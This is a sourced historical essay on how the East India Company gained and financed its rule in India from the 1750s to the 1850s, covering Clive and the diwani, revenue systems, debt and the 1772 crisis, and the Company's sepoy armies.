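The economic historian Tirthankar Roy thinks the Company came to rule India largely because many Indians preferred it to the alternatives. *The Birth of Modern India*, Open Magazine's review of his history of the Indian economy from 1707 to 1857, sets out his reasons. As the Mughal empire broke up, its successor states fought constantly and had little revenue, so they extorted money from their merchants and bankers, sometimes killing them. Maratha armies from western India raided Bengal in the 1740s. Wealthy families moved themselves and their capital to Calcutta, Madras and Bombay, where the Company offered more safety. It was also more likely than most Indian rulers to repay a loan.

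The private debts in Calcutta fit this account well. An Indian who had lent money to an English trader had a direct interest in the trader's success and would lose his money if a nawab drove the English out.

Roy is more cautious in his own 2010 paper about how much this explains. He points out that Indian rulers depended on private bankers just as heavily as the Company did, and that merchants and the Company often deeply distrusted each other. Bankers also tend to support governments that already look stable, so their support may have followed the Company's success rather than caused it. Some of the review's evidence also comes from much later, such as the help merchants gave the British during the rebellion of 1857.

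The Jagat Seths were also probably not choosing Company rule in 1757. They were already at the centre of Bengal's government, and the plan was to install another nawab. They may well have thought they were hiring the English for that job alone. Roy's argument better explains how the Company found lenders and suppliers once it held power than why Siraj-ud-daula's bankers turned against him.

### Clive's letter to Pitt

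Clive soon thought of going further. On 7 January 1759 he wrote from Calcutta to William Pitt the Elder that the Company could take the sovereignty of Bengal for itself. He argued that Mir Jafar was old and would drop the English when it suited him, that Mir Jafar's son was an enemy, and that two thousand European soldiers would be enough to deal with either of them. He expected the Mughal emperor to confirm the change in return for 5 million rupees a year, because the nawabs had mostly stopped paying him. The emperor's court had already invited Clive to take charge of collecting this payment as diwan, the official responsible for a province's revenue. Clive had declined for the time being, to avoid alarming Mir Jafar and because he did not expect the Company to send enough troops.

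Clive doubted, however, that the Company should rule. He wrote that such a dominion might be "too extensive for a mercantile Company", and he feared that the Company could not hold Bengal without the nation's help. He asked Pitt to consider whether the government should take on the project itself. He estimated the income at more than £2 million a year and suggested using part of it to reduce the national debt. He told Pitt that he had shared the plan with nobody else, so he was bypassing the directors.

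Clive's former secretary, John Walsh, carried the letter to England but did not see Pitt until late November. Pitt thought the plan practicable but delicate. The Company's charter had about twenty years to run, and the judges seemed to think that its conquests belonged to it and not to the Crown. Pitt thought neither the Company nor the Crown was fit to have Bengal. So much revenue in the king's hands would endanger English liberties, and Clive's successors might not be up to the job. Walsh warned him that if the state did nothing, the Company would eventually take the province for its own safety, apart from the money. He left believing that "it will be left to the Company to do what they please".

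Clive left India early in 1760, before Walsh's report could have reached him. But the exchange weakens the claim that London was simply ignorant of what might happen in Bengal. Almost six years before the diwani, the most powerful minister in Britain had heard that the Company could take the province and probably would. He objected to every possible owner and did not choose between them.

### Mir Qasim and the duties on private trade

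In 1760, Clive's successor as governor, Henry Vansittart, and his colleagues in Calcutta deposed Mir Jafar without waiting for London's approval. They replaced him with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim, who granted the Company more revenue. Changing the nawab had by then become a source of income for the Company's officers, since the new nawab was expected to reward them for putting him on the throne.

With the nawabs so weak, English private traders went into Bengal's internal trade on a much larger scale. They used the Company's passes to avoid duties that their Indian competitors paid. The nawab Mir Qasim objected, and Governor Vansittart agreed with him that the English should pay 9 per cent, still much less than Indian merchants paid. Most of the Calcutta council, who were private traders themselves, rejected the agreement. Mir Qasim then abolished the inland duties for everyone, which cost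 him revenue but put Bengali merchants on equal terms with the English. The council insisted that he restore the duties for Indians, and the dispute led to war in 1763.

This quarrel fits the third view better than anything else in the Company's history. The Company's exports to Europe were already duty-free, and its shareholders had nothing to gain from making its employees' inland salt trade cheaper. The councillors used the Company's army to protect an advantage in their own businesses.

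The directors in London had made matters worse without meaning to. Before leaving, Clive and four members of his council had sent them a furious reply to a letter of reprimand, calling its language "most unworthy yourselves and us". They warned that if the directors went on rewarding favourites and listening to gossip, employees would stay only as long as their own needs required. The directors responded by recalling the four councillors. This removed some of the most moderate and experienced men in Bengal, and their replacements included some of Vansittart's opponents. From London, the directors could not tell how the dismissals would affect a council they had never seen at work.

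The council restored Mir Jafar in place of Mir Qasim in 1763. Mir Jafar then had to compensate English traders for their private losses in the war, and a Company committee in Bengal later investigated the payments. The dispute over Vansittart's government continued in London until the end of 1767 and produced a resolution that the National Archives catalogue describes as "a modified disapproval".

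Mir Qasim fled west and found two allies, the ruler of the neighbouring province of Awadh and the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam. The Company's army beat all three at Buxar on 23 October 1764. It had only 850 Europeans, 5,300 sepoys and 20 field guns, and the battle, unlike Plassey, was very hard fought. Afterwards, according to *Micro-history Lost in a Global Narrative*, the emperor sent the Company's commander a robe of honour that he had worn himself.

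### The grant of August 1765

When Clive returned to Bengal as governor in 1765, he no longer doubted what the Company should do. "We must indeed become the Nabobs ourselves in Fact, if not in Name", he wrote that year, in a letter that *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* quotes. Marshall thinks this was when Clive first seriously planned to take the whole province for the Company. The idea was six years old, but by now little of the nawab's government was left to overthrow.

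Clive met the emperor Shah Alam at Allahabad and offered to revive an old Mughal arrangement. The emperors had once appointed two officials in each province to check each other. The nazim ran the civil administration, and the diwan collected the revenue and sent the emperor his share. The nawabs had taken over both roles and stopped sending the money. Clive proposed that the Company become the emperor's diwan and resume the payments to him.

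According to Banglapedia's *Diwani*, the emperor appointed the Company diwan of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa on 12 August 1765, in return for 2.6 million rupees a year. On 30 September the Company agreed to pay the new nawab, a minor, 5.3 million rupees a year for his household and the costs of civil administration. It would make both payments from the provinces' taxes and keep the rest as profit. Clive left tax collection to Indian officials under Muhammad Reza Khan, who served as deputy to both the nawab and the Company.

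The emperor's 2.6 million was about half of what Clive had been ready to pay him in 1759. Shah Alam was in a poor position to bargain, since he had lost a battle and had no capital to live in. He also didn't control the provinces whose taxes he was granting. Bengal and Bihar had been independent since the 1740s, and the Marathas occupied Orissa. The deal gave him an income and gave the Company, which already had the army, a legal claim to the taxes. The directors heard about it months after Clive had made it.

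### How much of this was London's doing

Between 1756 and 1765, people in India made every important decision before the directors in London could reply, and against their general orders. This supports the third view, but it does not settle who was responsible, because the directors chose to keep every conquest once they heard about it.

*Inadvertent Expansion* gives some reasons a government might do this. By the time the news arrives, the agents have already paid for the conquest, so giving up the territory looks like a waste. People at home support their countrymen abroad, and a retreat would hurt the nation's prestige. Governments in the study usually gave territory back only when keeping it risked serious trouble with another power. The Company's army had beaten the French in India by 1761, so France could not force the Company out of Bengal.

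London also had a financial reason to stay in India. In 1756 the directors told a minister that the government's duties on Asian goods came to four times the shareholders' dividend, and that losing the Indian settlements would damage public credit. The Company lent heavily to the state, so its failure would have hurt the government's finances. After the conquest of Bengal Britain had more to lose, and by 1773 people were warning that the loss of India would mean "a national bankruptcy".

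In December 1766 Thomas Rous, the Company's deputy chairman, wrote to Clive that the employees' way of making fortunes was "contrary to good faith & honor" because it deprived the nawab of his revenues. The Company itself had taken over those revenues sixteen months earlier. Parker believes that the older directors sincerely respected Indian rulers, and Rous may have been sincere too. But he objected to private men taking the money, and the directors did not offer to return the Company's share.

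The directors in London had also paid their employees little, let them trade for themselves and given them command of an army, so it was predictable that some would use the army to help their own trade. Nor did Clive invent the idea of an Indian revenue for the Company, since the directors of the 1680s had wanted one. Robins believes that the desire persisted after those directors were defeated, but the evidence is thin. The directors of the 1750s were mostly City merchants who thought that wars would cost more than they brought in.

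Welsch notes that early historians who blamed the employees wanted to distance London from the conquest. The House of Commons took a similar approach in 1773. Its *Report from the Committee* divided the Company's history at 1757 and 1765, and set out to describe how employees had behaved in each period, including the presents they took and the trade they carried on.

By the 1760s it was getting harder to separate London from the Company's employees in India, because those employees were coming home. Parker shows that former employees joined the Court of Directors in growing numbers, and that those from Bengal brought a contempt for Indian governments that the older merchants had not shared. One of them, Luke Scrafton, drafted the directors' letters to Bengal. Clive also had his own party among the shareholders. In the Company elections of 1764 and 1765, the prime minister George Grenville's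 Treasury secretary worked with Clive's agents to put up candidates against Laurence Sulivan, the dominant director of the time. Ministers were helping Clive's friends win control of the Company just as he was going out to govern Bengal, though this does not prove that they wanted him to take it. Clive had a large personal interest in the outcome, because he held a jagir, a grant of the yearly revenue from an area of Bengal, and needed the directors to let him keep it. When he came home for the last time, he withdrew his support from directors who had hesitated to extend it.

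## How taxes, trade and war paid for one another

The Company's surplus from Bengal's taxes was in rupees in Calcutta, but its shareholders wanted dividends in pounds in London. The Company moved the money by spending it on cotton cloth and raw silk, which it shipped to London and sold there. It called these purchases its "investment". Burke discusses the effects of this "revenue investment" in a 1783 committee report, included in *The Works of the Right Honourable Edmund Burke*.

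### From silver to taxes

Before it ruled Bengal, the Company paid for Indian goods mostly with silver, because few English products sold well in India. It shipped about £586,000 of silver and gold there a year between 1734 and 1760, but only about £17,000 a year between 1776 and 1785. *Measuring Colonial Extraction* (Nogues-Marco, 2020) uses the Company's budgets to show how taxes replaced silver. Private merchants could use the tax money too. The Company could pay an Indian seller in rupees from its taxes, and the London merchant buying the goods would then repay the Company in pounds, so no silver left Britain. John Shore, governor-general in the 1790s, said of the Company's role in the country that as merchants "they engross its trade" and as sovereigns "they appropriate the revenues".

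Tax revenue covered other expenses before it bought any cloth. In 1773 the Committee of Secrecy's *Third Report* to the House of Commons traced where each presidency's revenue had gone. The money paid first for that presidency's own government and soldiers. Some then went to the other presidencies and to China, and the rest went to the investment. The trading accounts also included some of the army's costs. The Company entered the cost of raising recruits, about £17,505 a year, under "charges of merchandise", and the cost of shipping them to India under freight.

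The taxes replaced silver only temporarily. Roy (2023), in *The Permanent Settlement and the Emergence of a British State*, estimates that the investment took about a third of Bengal's revenue at its peak. Within a few years the army and administration had become so expensive that the Company in Calcutta was buying goods with bills payable in London and with bonds at 8 per cent interest. From 1785 the Company was again sending more than £500,000 of silver and gold a year. Roy also points out that all the European companies in India needed less silver in this period because Indian lenders gave them credit. Bengal's taxes therefore explain only part of the fall in silver shipments.

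The link between taxes and war lasted longer. Taxes paid for soldiers, who won land that could be taxed. In 1799 the Company defeated Mysore, a powerful state in southern India, and took part of its territory. In 1801 the nawab of Awadh, who owed the Company money for its troops, gave up a large part of his land. The Company kept the nawab's tax demand there for two years, then raised it by 24 per cent. Its total land revenue rose from £6.1 million in 1797–98 to £10.8 million five years later.

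### Salt, opium and tea

Two monopolies brought in most of the rest. Salt had been a state monopoly under the Mughals, and the Company kept it. Everyone needed salt, so this was in effect a tax on the whole population. The salt monopoly brought in £0.84 million in 1787–88, or 12 per cent of revenue.

The Company set up its opium monopoly in the 1770s. It advanced money to cultivators, who had to sell it their crop, and it then sold the opium at Calcutta. At first nobody was sure whether the proceeds were a tax or a trading profit. The Calcutta council decided to count them as public revenue, probably on the advice of one of its members, Philip Francis. Mann (2002), in *From Ledger to Budget*, calls this the first attempt to separate the Company's commercial profits from public money. (This Mann is a historian of India and not the sociologist who wrote about the sources of power.)

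Opium helped the Company buy tea in China, where merchants mostly wanted silver in exchange. The Chinese government banned the drug, so the Company sold it at Calcutta and left private traders to carry it to China. The traders sold it for silver, which they gave to the Company's agents at Canton in exchange for bills payable in London. The agents used the silver to buy tea. The Company made money when it sold the opium at Calcutta and again when it sold the tea in London.

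Parliament made this trade more important in 1784, when it cut the British duty on tea from about 120 per cent to 12.5 per cent. Ministers expected people to drink much more tea, so the Company would need more money in China to buy it.

Opium became a major source of revenue only after the Company had lost the tea trade. It brought in £1.3 million in 1832–33, just before the Company stopped trading, and £6.9 million in 1857–58. More than four-fifths of the growth since 1787 came in those 25 years. By then the Company no longer needed silver to buy tea, and opium served only as a tax that buyers in China ultimately paid to the government of India.

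### Who paid the land tax

Land was always the largest source of revenue, but the Company did not know how much the land could yield. The zamindars who collected the land tax in Bengal had good reason to understate what they received. In the early 1770s the Company auctioned the right to collect the tax, expecting competing bids to reveal what each estate was worth. Many of the winners were rich outsiders. The zamindars still had influence over their tenants and could obstruct the newcomers, and cultivators played the two sides against each other. According to Roy, the auctions brought in less than the Company had hoped, and the income was unsteady.

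Warren Hastings, then governor-general, wanted to value the land before settling anything. He thought most zamindars were minors, fools or cheats. His inquiry employed two junior officials and a few Indian assistants to cover a region of about forty million people. Philip Francis, his opponent on the council, thought the project hopeless because harvests varied so much from year to year. Francis proposed a fixed and moderate tax on the zamindars, backed by the threat of selling the estates of those who did not pay.

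The Permanent Settlement of 1793 adopted much of Francis's plan, but not its moderate tax. Under Lord Cornwallis, governor-general from 1786, the Company gave the zamindars of Bengal legal ownership of their estates, which they could sell, mortgage or bequeath. New courts would protect their title. In return, each zamindar owed a tax that the Company promised never to raise. The Company set this tax higher than past collections, expecting landholders who could not pay to lose their estates to people who could. By one estimate, as much as a third of the land went to auction in the first three decades. Many buyers were Indian employees of the Company who understood the new rules.

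Historians often describe the Settlement as an attempt to create English-style landlords in Bengal. In 1963 the historian Ranajit Guha traced it instead to French economists who regarded land as the source of wealth. Roy objects that neither theory explains why a plan the council was debating in 1777 took sixteen years to become law. He thinks the Company needed the zamindars' knowledge and waited until it had courts that could hold them to a contract. The delay is weaker evidence than he suggests, because Hastings opposed the plan and stayed in office until 1785. But Roy's account explains why the Company made a bargain with men it distrusted.

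It used different arrangements in other parts of India, which Nogues-Marco sets out from an official summary of 1855.

| System | Where it was common | Who owed the tax | How officials set it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zamindari | Bengal and a small part of Madras | The zamindar | One sum for the estate, fixed for ever in Bengal |
| Ryotwari | Most of Madras and, in a modified form, Bombay | Each cultivator, or ryot | A rate for each field, based in Madras on its produce and average prices |
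| Village | The North-Western Provinces and parts of Bombay | Named members of the village, who collected from the other proprietors | One sum for the whole village, which officials could revise after a number of years |

Under the ryotwari and village systems, the Company could take a share of later growth, which it had given up in Bengal. But officials had to assess fields or villages one by one, which required much more information. By the time the Company applied ryotwari to the Maratha lands it took in 1818, it could afford such surveys.

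The tax could be very heavy under any of them. In 1817 the revenue board at Madras reported that in some districts the government took 60 or 70 per cent of the produce. During the 1820s the Company reduced the Madras rate to about a third of the gross produce but collected it more strictly, and its total receipts rose.

### Two budgets

Nogues-Marco extracted figures at five-year intervals from the accounts the Company compiled for Parliament. The table below compares revenue and expenses in her first and last years, in millions of pounds. The percentages are shares of gross revenue in the upper part and of expenses in the lower part.

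| | 1787–88 | 1857–58 |
|---|---|---|
| Land revenue | 5.51 (78%) | 15.32 (48%) |
| Salt | 0.84 (12%) | 2.13 (7%) |
| Opium | 0.29 (4%) | 6.86 (22%) |
| Customs | 0.33 (5%) | 2.15 (7%) |
| Other revenue | 0.11 (1%) | 5.25 (17%) |
| **Gross revenue** | **7.08** | **31.71** |
| Collection costs and allowances to local rulers | 1.52 | 6.23 |
| **Net revenue** | **5.56** | **25.48** |
| Army | 3.15 (74%) | 15.96 (48%) |
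| Civil government, courts and police | 0.64 (15%) | 6.66 (20%) |
| Interest on debt | none listed | 2.20 (7%) |
| Charges in England | none listed | 4.49 (13%) |
| Marine, buildings and other | 0.44 (10%) | 4.04 (12%) |
| **Total expenses** | **4.23** | **33.35** |
| **Balance** | **+1.33** | **−7.86** |

In 1787–88 the Company spent about a fifth of the gross revenue on collection, including pensions to Indian rulers and their families, which were part of the price of taking over their lands peacefully. It spent more than half of the rest on the army. After all its listed expenses, the Company had £1.33 million, or 19 per cent of gross revenue, left to spend on goods for London.

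That surplus is probably too high, because the table lists no interest on debt before 1832–33. According to Mann, the Company told Parliament in 1784 that interest on its Indian debt cost £711,248 a year. If the charge was similar four years later and the budget left it out, the real surplus was about half as large.

The deficit of 1857–58 is also misleading, because a large part of the Company's own army rebelled in 1857. Five years earlier, military spending had been £9.7 million and the budget had shown a surplus of £9,402. The £6.3 million increase in army costs accounts for most of the deficit. Still, the Company's government had only just covered its costs in a fairly ordinary year and had nothing saved for a crisis. It had also run deficits in 1842–43 and 1847–48.

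The "charges in England" in the second budget include pensions, the cost of British troops serving in India and, from 1834, the shareholders' dividend. By then the Company no longer had trading profits, so Indian taxpayers were paying its investors directly.

According to Nogues-Marco, Parliament's charter acts of 1793 and 1813 set the order in which the Company was to spend its Indian revenue. After covering the costs of collection, the Company had to pay for the army and navy, then interest on its debts in India, then its civil and commercial staff. It could then buy goods in India and China to send to Britain, and only after that did it have to repay the principal of its debts in India. Because Parliament wrote the Company's financial cycle into law, it is hard to treat the cycle as a private arrangement that ministers merely tolerated.

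### Why the Company could keep fighting

Other Indian states also taxed land and spent the money on soldiers. In the late eighteenth century, the Peshwa, the chief minister who led the Marathas, spent about 80 per cent of his revenue on the military. The Company spent 81 per cent in 1796–97. But the Peshwa's revenue fell from £4 million in 1765 to £1.6 million just before the Company took over his lands in 1818, while the Company's kept growing. Roy, who compiled these figures in his 2010 paper, attributes the contrast to geography, the way each side raised troops, and the Company's treatment of landholders.

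The Company held the floodplains of the lower Ganges, where an acre could yield perhaps four times as much as one in the dry interior. Roy estimates that Bengal produced £52 of revenue per square mile in 1795, while Mysore produced £14 after its defeat. Rulers of poor, thinly settled country had to police more land for each pound they collected.

Most Indian rulers also relied on commanders who brought their own troops, and often paid them with the right to collect taxes from an area. This saved cash at the start of a war, but each war left the ruler with less revenue to pay for the next. Commanders who had paid for their own men were also reluctant to lose them. At Panipat in 1761, when an Afghan-led army defeated the Marathas, irregulars and camp followers outnumbered the regular Maratha soldiers by eight to one. The Company paid its regular troops from its own treasury, so the taxes from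 conquered land went back into it.

In Roy's view, the sale of estates completed the change. Many zamindars had kept armed men, and earlier rulers might have to send a force to collect taxes from them. The Company could offer a landholder secure property and threaten to sell it if he fell behind on his taxes. Within a few years, the landlords of Bengal had largely ceased to be a military class. No Indian ruler could easily copy this, because he depended on his commanders and landholders to fight his wars.

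Some of Roy's own evidence weakens this explanation. He acknowledges that the nawabs of Bengal and Awadh had ruled the same floodplains without becoming the strongest powers in India. Revenue per square mile is also a doubtful measure of fertility, because it depends partly on how much tax reached the treasury. In 1853 the Company collected £75 per square mile in the North-Western Provinces, while the ruler of neighbouring Awadh collected £48. Both lay in the Ganges plain, so much of the gap may be due to how the Company collected taxes.

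The timing is a problem for Roy's argument about property. Bengal's revenue had risen from about £2 million under the last nawabs to more than £5 million by around 1790, before the Permanent Settlement. Estates had become easier to sell during the preceding twenty years, which supports Roy's case somewhat. But the Company's total land revenue fell slightly between 1792–93 and 1797–98, in the first years of the new system, and then jumped with the conquests. The Settlement may have made Bengal's taxes more reliable, and so made borrowing easier, but it is less convincing as the reason they grew.

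Mysore was an exception to the general decline of Indian states. Its rulers Haidar Ali and Tipu Sultan increased its revenue from £0.8 million in 1770 to £2.8 million in 1792, mainly by conquest, while fighting the Company. Awadh's finances declined partly because the Company charged it for protection. So the Company could outlast its rivals partly because it took their money and land.

The contrast in troops and pay looks like the strongest part of Roy's argument, because it explains why the Company could strengthen its treasury by winning a war, while Indian rulers who won often strengthened their commanders.

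Taxes alone could not pay for the Company's wars. Roy finds that it raised 90 per cent of its war finance in India, where interest rates were about twice those in England. He concludes that it competed with Indian states for the same loans and could carry more debt because it had more revenue. It may also have had an advantage in borrowing from Europeans living in India. According to Nogues-Marco, they held about 74 per cent of its registered debt of £27.6 million in 1836. Many were its own civil servants, lending back money they had earned under its rule. A Maratha ruler could not have borrowed from these Europeans on similar terms. But 1836 was well after the main wars, and Indian lenders may have held a larger share earlier.

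### Debt and the crisis of 1772

The Company was already losing money when it took over the diwani, the right to collect Bengal's taxes. Mann reports that its military operations between 1754 and 1766 cost £8.5 million, while its revenues came to £6.3 million. The directors expected the diwani to produce a surplus of about £1.5 million a year, but the debt kept growing. In 1767 the accountants in London put the Company's total deficit, including its debts in India, at more than £5.2 million.

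The directors struggled to find out how bad the Company's finances were. Military spending was scattered through the Calcutta ledgers, sometimes as a single round sum, and the accounts from Patna had been missing since 1764. When Calcutta left out more than £200,000 of interest payments, the accountant in London worked out the missing sum. The council replied that it was astonished the money had escaped "so many different Accountants and Sub-Accountants". Mann suspects that some of the confusion was deliberate and hid employees' private dealings.

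The Company had a larger problem that good accounts would not have solved. It could pay soldiers in Calcutta from Bengal's taxes, but to pay creditors in London it first had to turn those taxes into goods and sell them. The directors wanted more goods, but buyers in London were not buying them fast enough. Sales rose from £1.9 million in 1761–62 to £3.5 million in 1768–69, yet the value of unsold stock also rose, from less than £1 million in the late 1750s to almost £3 million in 1769.

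Meanwhile, employees were sending their fortunes home through the Company. They paid rupees into the Calcutta treasury and received bills of exchange, which ordered the Company to pay them in London. The council in Calcutta could spend the rupees at once on soldiers or cloth, but the directors had to find the pounds later. In March 1769 the directors tried to limit the practice by tying any increase in bills to the size of the shipment home, so Calcutta could issue more bills if it sent more cloth and silk. The Company still had to sell those extra goods to cover the extra bills.

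*The East India Company crisis of 1772* (Bowen, 2009) describes how, by the summer of 1771, it was clear that the Company's employees in Bengal had gone far beyond the directors' limits of 1768 and 1769. That spring, bills worth about £1 million had been on their way to London without anyone at headquarters knowing. Men in India had again done what the directors had tried to prevent, this time by committing the Company to pay money in London that it did not have.

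Mann dates the Company's insolvency to 1771, when these bills arrived, but it kept going on credit for another year. Then in June 1772 the banker Alexander Fordyce fled London owing £100,000, and his firm stopped paying its debts. About twenty major houses had failed by the end of the month, according to American Heritage's *1772 two hundred and twenty five years ago*. In September the Company borrowed from the Bank of England and promised to repay the loan from a sale of goods later that month. Buyers were so scarce that it had to postpone most of the sale.

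The banking panic determined when the Company ran out of money, but its finances were already weak. It had the debts, the unsold goods and most of the bills before Fordyce fled, and a devastating famine in 1769–70 had reduced what Bengal could pay. According to an article from the University of Cambridge, the credit freeze hastened the over-extended Company's loss of independence. The government rescued it with the loan of 1773, on terms the directors had strongly opposed.

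The debt built up again. In 1784 the Company reported bonded debts of more than £4 million in India, and another £2.7 million of bills that the directors had yet to accept. Henry Dundas, the minister who dominated the new Board of Control, wanted to move the Indian debt to London, where interest would be 5 per cent instead of 9. The Company would pay it off from the extra tea it expected to sell, and Dundas's board calculated that it could consolidate the whole debt by the end of 1793. Nathaniel Smith, the Company's deputy chairman, warned that the plan could work only if there were no wars.

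The Company fought several wars, above all against Mysore and the Marathas, and its creditors in India disliked the exchange rate it offered them. By law, it could buy goods for the China trade only after paying for the army and the interest on its debt, and the wars had used up the money. In 1799 the directors, with Dundas's consent, therefore told their officials to borrow in India so that they could keep buying those goods. Roy puts the Company's interest-bearing debt at 120 per cent of its revenue in 1793 and more than 300 per cent in 1809.

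When Parliament ended the Company's trade in 1833, it had to decide which of these debts belonged to the merchants and which to the government of India. Macaulay told the House of Commons that the difficulties were "not arithmetical, but political". He saw no satisfactory way to divide the accounts because the Company had been both trader and ruler for so long, and he recommended a compromise. Parliament charged all the debts to Indian revenue, including those the Company had run up in trade, and released the directors and shareholders from liability.

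## Why soldiers served the Company and when they disobeyed

Soldiers were the Company's largest expense in India, and in the 1840s about 85 per cent of them were Indians. They were volunteers, so the Company had to offer terms they would accept, and at first it had to compete with Indian rulers for recruits.

### Three armies and the king's regiments

Bengal, Madras and Bombay each raised its own army. Madras formed the first battalions of sepoys in the mid-eighteenth century, according to *The Company's Sword* (Welsch, 2022). British laws limited the Company's recruiting at home, so it relied more on Indian soldiers. An encyclopedia entry, *Indian Army*, shows how fast the three armies grew.

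| Army | 1763 | 1805 |
|---|---|---|
| Bengal | 6,680 | 64,000 |
| Madras | 9,000 | 64,000 |
| Bombay | 2,550 | 26,500 |
| **Total** | **18,230** | **154,500** |

By then the Company had more soldiers than the British Army, by Welsch's count. An 1856 gazetteer, reproduced by Victorian Web, lists 249,399 men in the Company's forces in 1845, of whom 13,715 were European. Another 28,112 men belonged to royal regiments serving in India. By 1851 the combined total was 289,529, including 49,408 British soldiers.

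The British kept three armies in India, although a single army would have been cheaper and more efficient. Peers explains in *Between Mars and Mammon* that they feared Indian soldiers across the country might combine against them. If one army rebelled, they hoped to use another to put it down.

The British were also afraid of Indian commanders. In the 1760s Yusuf Khan, a talented officer in the Company's service at Madras, used his troops to try to set up his own kingdom, and the British hanged him in 1764. From 1784 every company of sepoys, the basic unit of a regiment, had to have a European commander. Indians could still become officers, but only by seniority, so they were often old by the time they were promoted and had little authority afterwards.

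British officers were supposed to know their sepoys, but they were often away from their regiments. Promotion from lieutenant to captain took about 14 years, and administrative and diplomatic posts paid much better than regimental duty. In 1830 only 40 per cent of the Bengal army's officers were with their regiments. The Indian officers did know the sepoys, but they had little reason to report trouble.

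The Company hired its royal regiments from the Crown, which lent the first of them in the 1750s. The charter of 1813 obliged the Company to pay for up to 20,000 royal troops. The Company also had a few European regiments of its own. British officials regarded all these men as a safeguard against the sepoys. In 1800 they thought one European to every four or five sepoys was safe. Twenty years later, after mutinies at Vellore and in Java, many wanted one to every three. They never got that ratio, and in 1845 there were between five and six Indian soldiers for every European. A European soldier in Bengal cost about £60 a year, twice as much as a sepoy, and was much more likely to die of disease.

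The Europeans were also harder to control. Officers worried that they would run amok in nearby villages, so they stationed sepoys near the barracks to keep the Europeans in.

### What a sepoy got for his service

A sepoy's basic pay was seven rupees (14 shillings) a month. According to *The Bengal Army and the outbreak of the Indian Mutiny* (David, 2001), a field labourer earned two to six rupees and a carpenter five to ten. The Company's European privates got a little over ten. Seven rupees was a good wage around 1800, and the Company paid it regularly, which few Indian rulers did.

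The Company also offered a pension. From 1837 a sepoy who was no longer fit for duty could retire after 15 years' service on four rupees a month, and a man disabled by wounds received seven. William Sleeman, a British officer who wrote about the Bengal army, thought the pension was probably the strongest bond between the government and its Indian soldiers. But it could be hard to qualify for. In 1857 the Bengal army's chief legal officer complained that medical boards sent worn-out men back to their regiments, where they spread discontent.

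Many Bengal sepoys came from small landholding families in Awadh and sent home most of what they earned. Having a son in the army also helped a family in court. The Company kept a representative, called a resident, at the nawab of Awadh's capital, and sepoys could ask him to take up their families' lawsuits. Peers cites research showing that the resident handled an average of 1,366 such petitions a year.

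The Bengal army preferred men of high caste, and its officers took great care to protect their status. In the 60th Bengal Native Infantry, 596 of 926 men in 1828 were Brahmins or Rajputs, the priestly and warrior castes. Officers seldom flogged them, although they flogged Europeans freely. A missionary baptised a sepoy at Meerut in 1819, and the commander removed the convert from the regiment because the other sepoys took the baptism as a threat to their religion.

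The Madras army treated its soldiers differently, recruiting from a wider range of castes and letting families live with the regiment. It arranged subsidised rice when prices were high and reserved places in each regiment for 80 boys, mostly orphans of its soldiers. Peers reports that it had a reputation for the lowest desertion rate of the Company's three armies.

Brahmins in the Madras and Bombay armies did not insist on the restrictions about duties and meals that Brahmins in the Bengal army did, so caste rules were probably not a fixed condition of Indian military service. Some British officials suspected that the Bengal sepoys had invented some of their customs, and David argues that they used caste to disguise complaints about pay and conditions. Even if the customs were recent, they could still matter to the sepoys. Respect for caste showed a Bengal sepoy that the army considered him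 better than a labourer, so he had reason to resist any order that treated him like one.

The terms got worse over time. Basic pay was still seven rupees in 1857, although the price of grain had nearly doubled since 1796. David concludes that a sepoy's pay had lost almost half its value. The loss may have been smaller for men whose families grew their own food, but the sepoys themselves had to buy theirs. The Company also charged them for much of their clothing and for moving their baggage.

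In the mid-1840s the governor-general, Sir Henry Hardinge, thought Indian soldiers stayed loyal because of pay, pensions, kind treatment and respect for their profession. He thought they also believed that all this was safer under the British, with their "irresistable good fortune", than under any Indian prince. A pension is worth little if the government that owes it may fall, so each victory made the Company a more attractive employer, and a serious defeat could have made it a less attractive one.

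### How Indian rulers paid for the Company's troops

Some of the Company's regiments cost it nothing because Indian rulers paid for them under subsidiary alliances. In return for the troops' protection, a ruler also gave up an independent foreign policy. Roy describes eighteenth-century India as a "market for protection", in which weaker states paid stronger ones to protect them from worse attackers. Afghans and Marathas were the main contenders in the north before the Company began competing with them.

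After winning the battle of Buxar in 1764, the Company gave most of Awadh back to its defeated nawab and agreed to help defend it at his expense. A 1773 treaty set the price at 210,000 rupees a month for each brigade he used. When the nawab died two years later, the Company made his son accept a new treaty that raised the price to 260,000 rupees and gave the Company Benares.

The son, Asaf-ud-daula, could not keep up the payments. In 1782 Warren Hastings pressed him for the arrears, and he seized treasure from his mother and grandmother. The seizure later became one of the charges at Hastings's trial. In 1798 the Company put a new nawab, Saadat Ali, on the throne and charged him 7.6 million rupees a year. The governor-general, Lord Wellesley, then demanded that he disband much of his army and pay for more Company regiments to replace it. When Saadat Ali said he might not be able to afford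 them, Wellesley asked for land as security. Under the treaty of 1801 the nawab gave up about half of Awadh, land that brought in about 13.5 million rupees a year.

Each demand left the nawab less able to refuse the next, because paying for an army he did not command left him less money for his own. The Company exchanged a debt that he might not pay for taxes it could collect itself. Awadh was also the Bengal army's best recruiting ground, so the nawabs had been paying for an army that drew heavily on their own subjects. Of 2,428 men listed for the 35th Bengal Native Infantry in the 1820s, 1,462 came from Awadh.

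Other states had similar treaties. Peers puts the Bengal treasury's gain from subsidies and ceded land at almost £4.7 million in 1828, after deducting the cost of governing that land. Some rulers also had to maintain their own troops for the Company's use. These troops, called contingents, usually served under British officers. When the Maratha Peshwa went to war with the Company in 1817, his contingent followed its British officers instead of him.

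### Refusals from 1766 to 1824

British officers in Bengal carried out the first large protest. They received an extra allowance for field service, called batta, and for some years had drawn double the usual rate. In 1766 Clive cut the allowance on the directors' orders. According to Macaulay's 1840 essay on Clive, two hundred officers agreed to resign on the same day, expecting that he could not run the army without them. Clive sent to Madras for replacements and arrested the leaders. Courts martial dismissed the leaders, but Clive let most of the younger men return. He could refuse to give in to the officers because the sepoys stayed loyal to him throughout.

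The sepoys at Vellore, a fort inland from Madras, rebelled in July 1806. New dress regulations had required a different turban and forbidden beards and caste marks on parade, and many sepoys feared that the government meant to make them Christians. They killed more than a hundred British soldiers. Cavalry from a nearby station retook the fort the same day and killed several hundred sepoys. The Madras government withdrew the regulations, and the Company's directors recalled the governor and the commander-in-chief.

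Welsch thinks the dress rules were only part of the cause. By 1806 the Company dominated military employment in southern India, and its civilian officials wanted a smaller army. A soldier who disliked the Company's terms had few other employers to turn to, and he might lose his job anyway. The British officers instead blamed civilians, who they said had interfered with the army and taught the sepoys to question their officers' orders.

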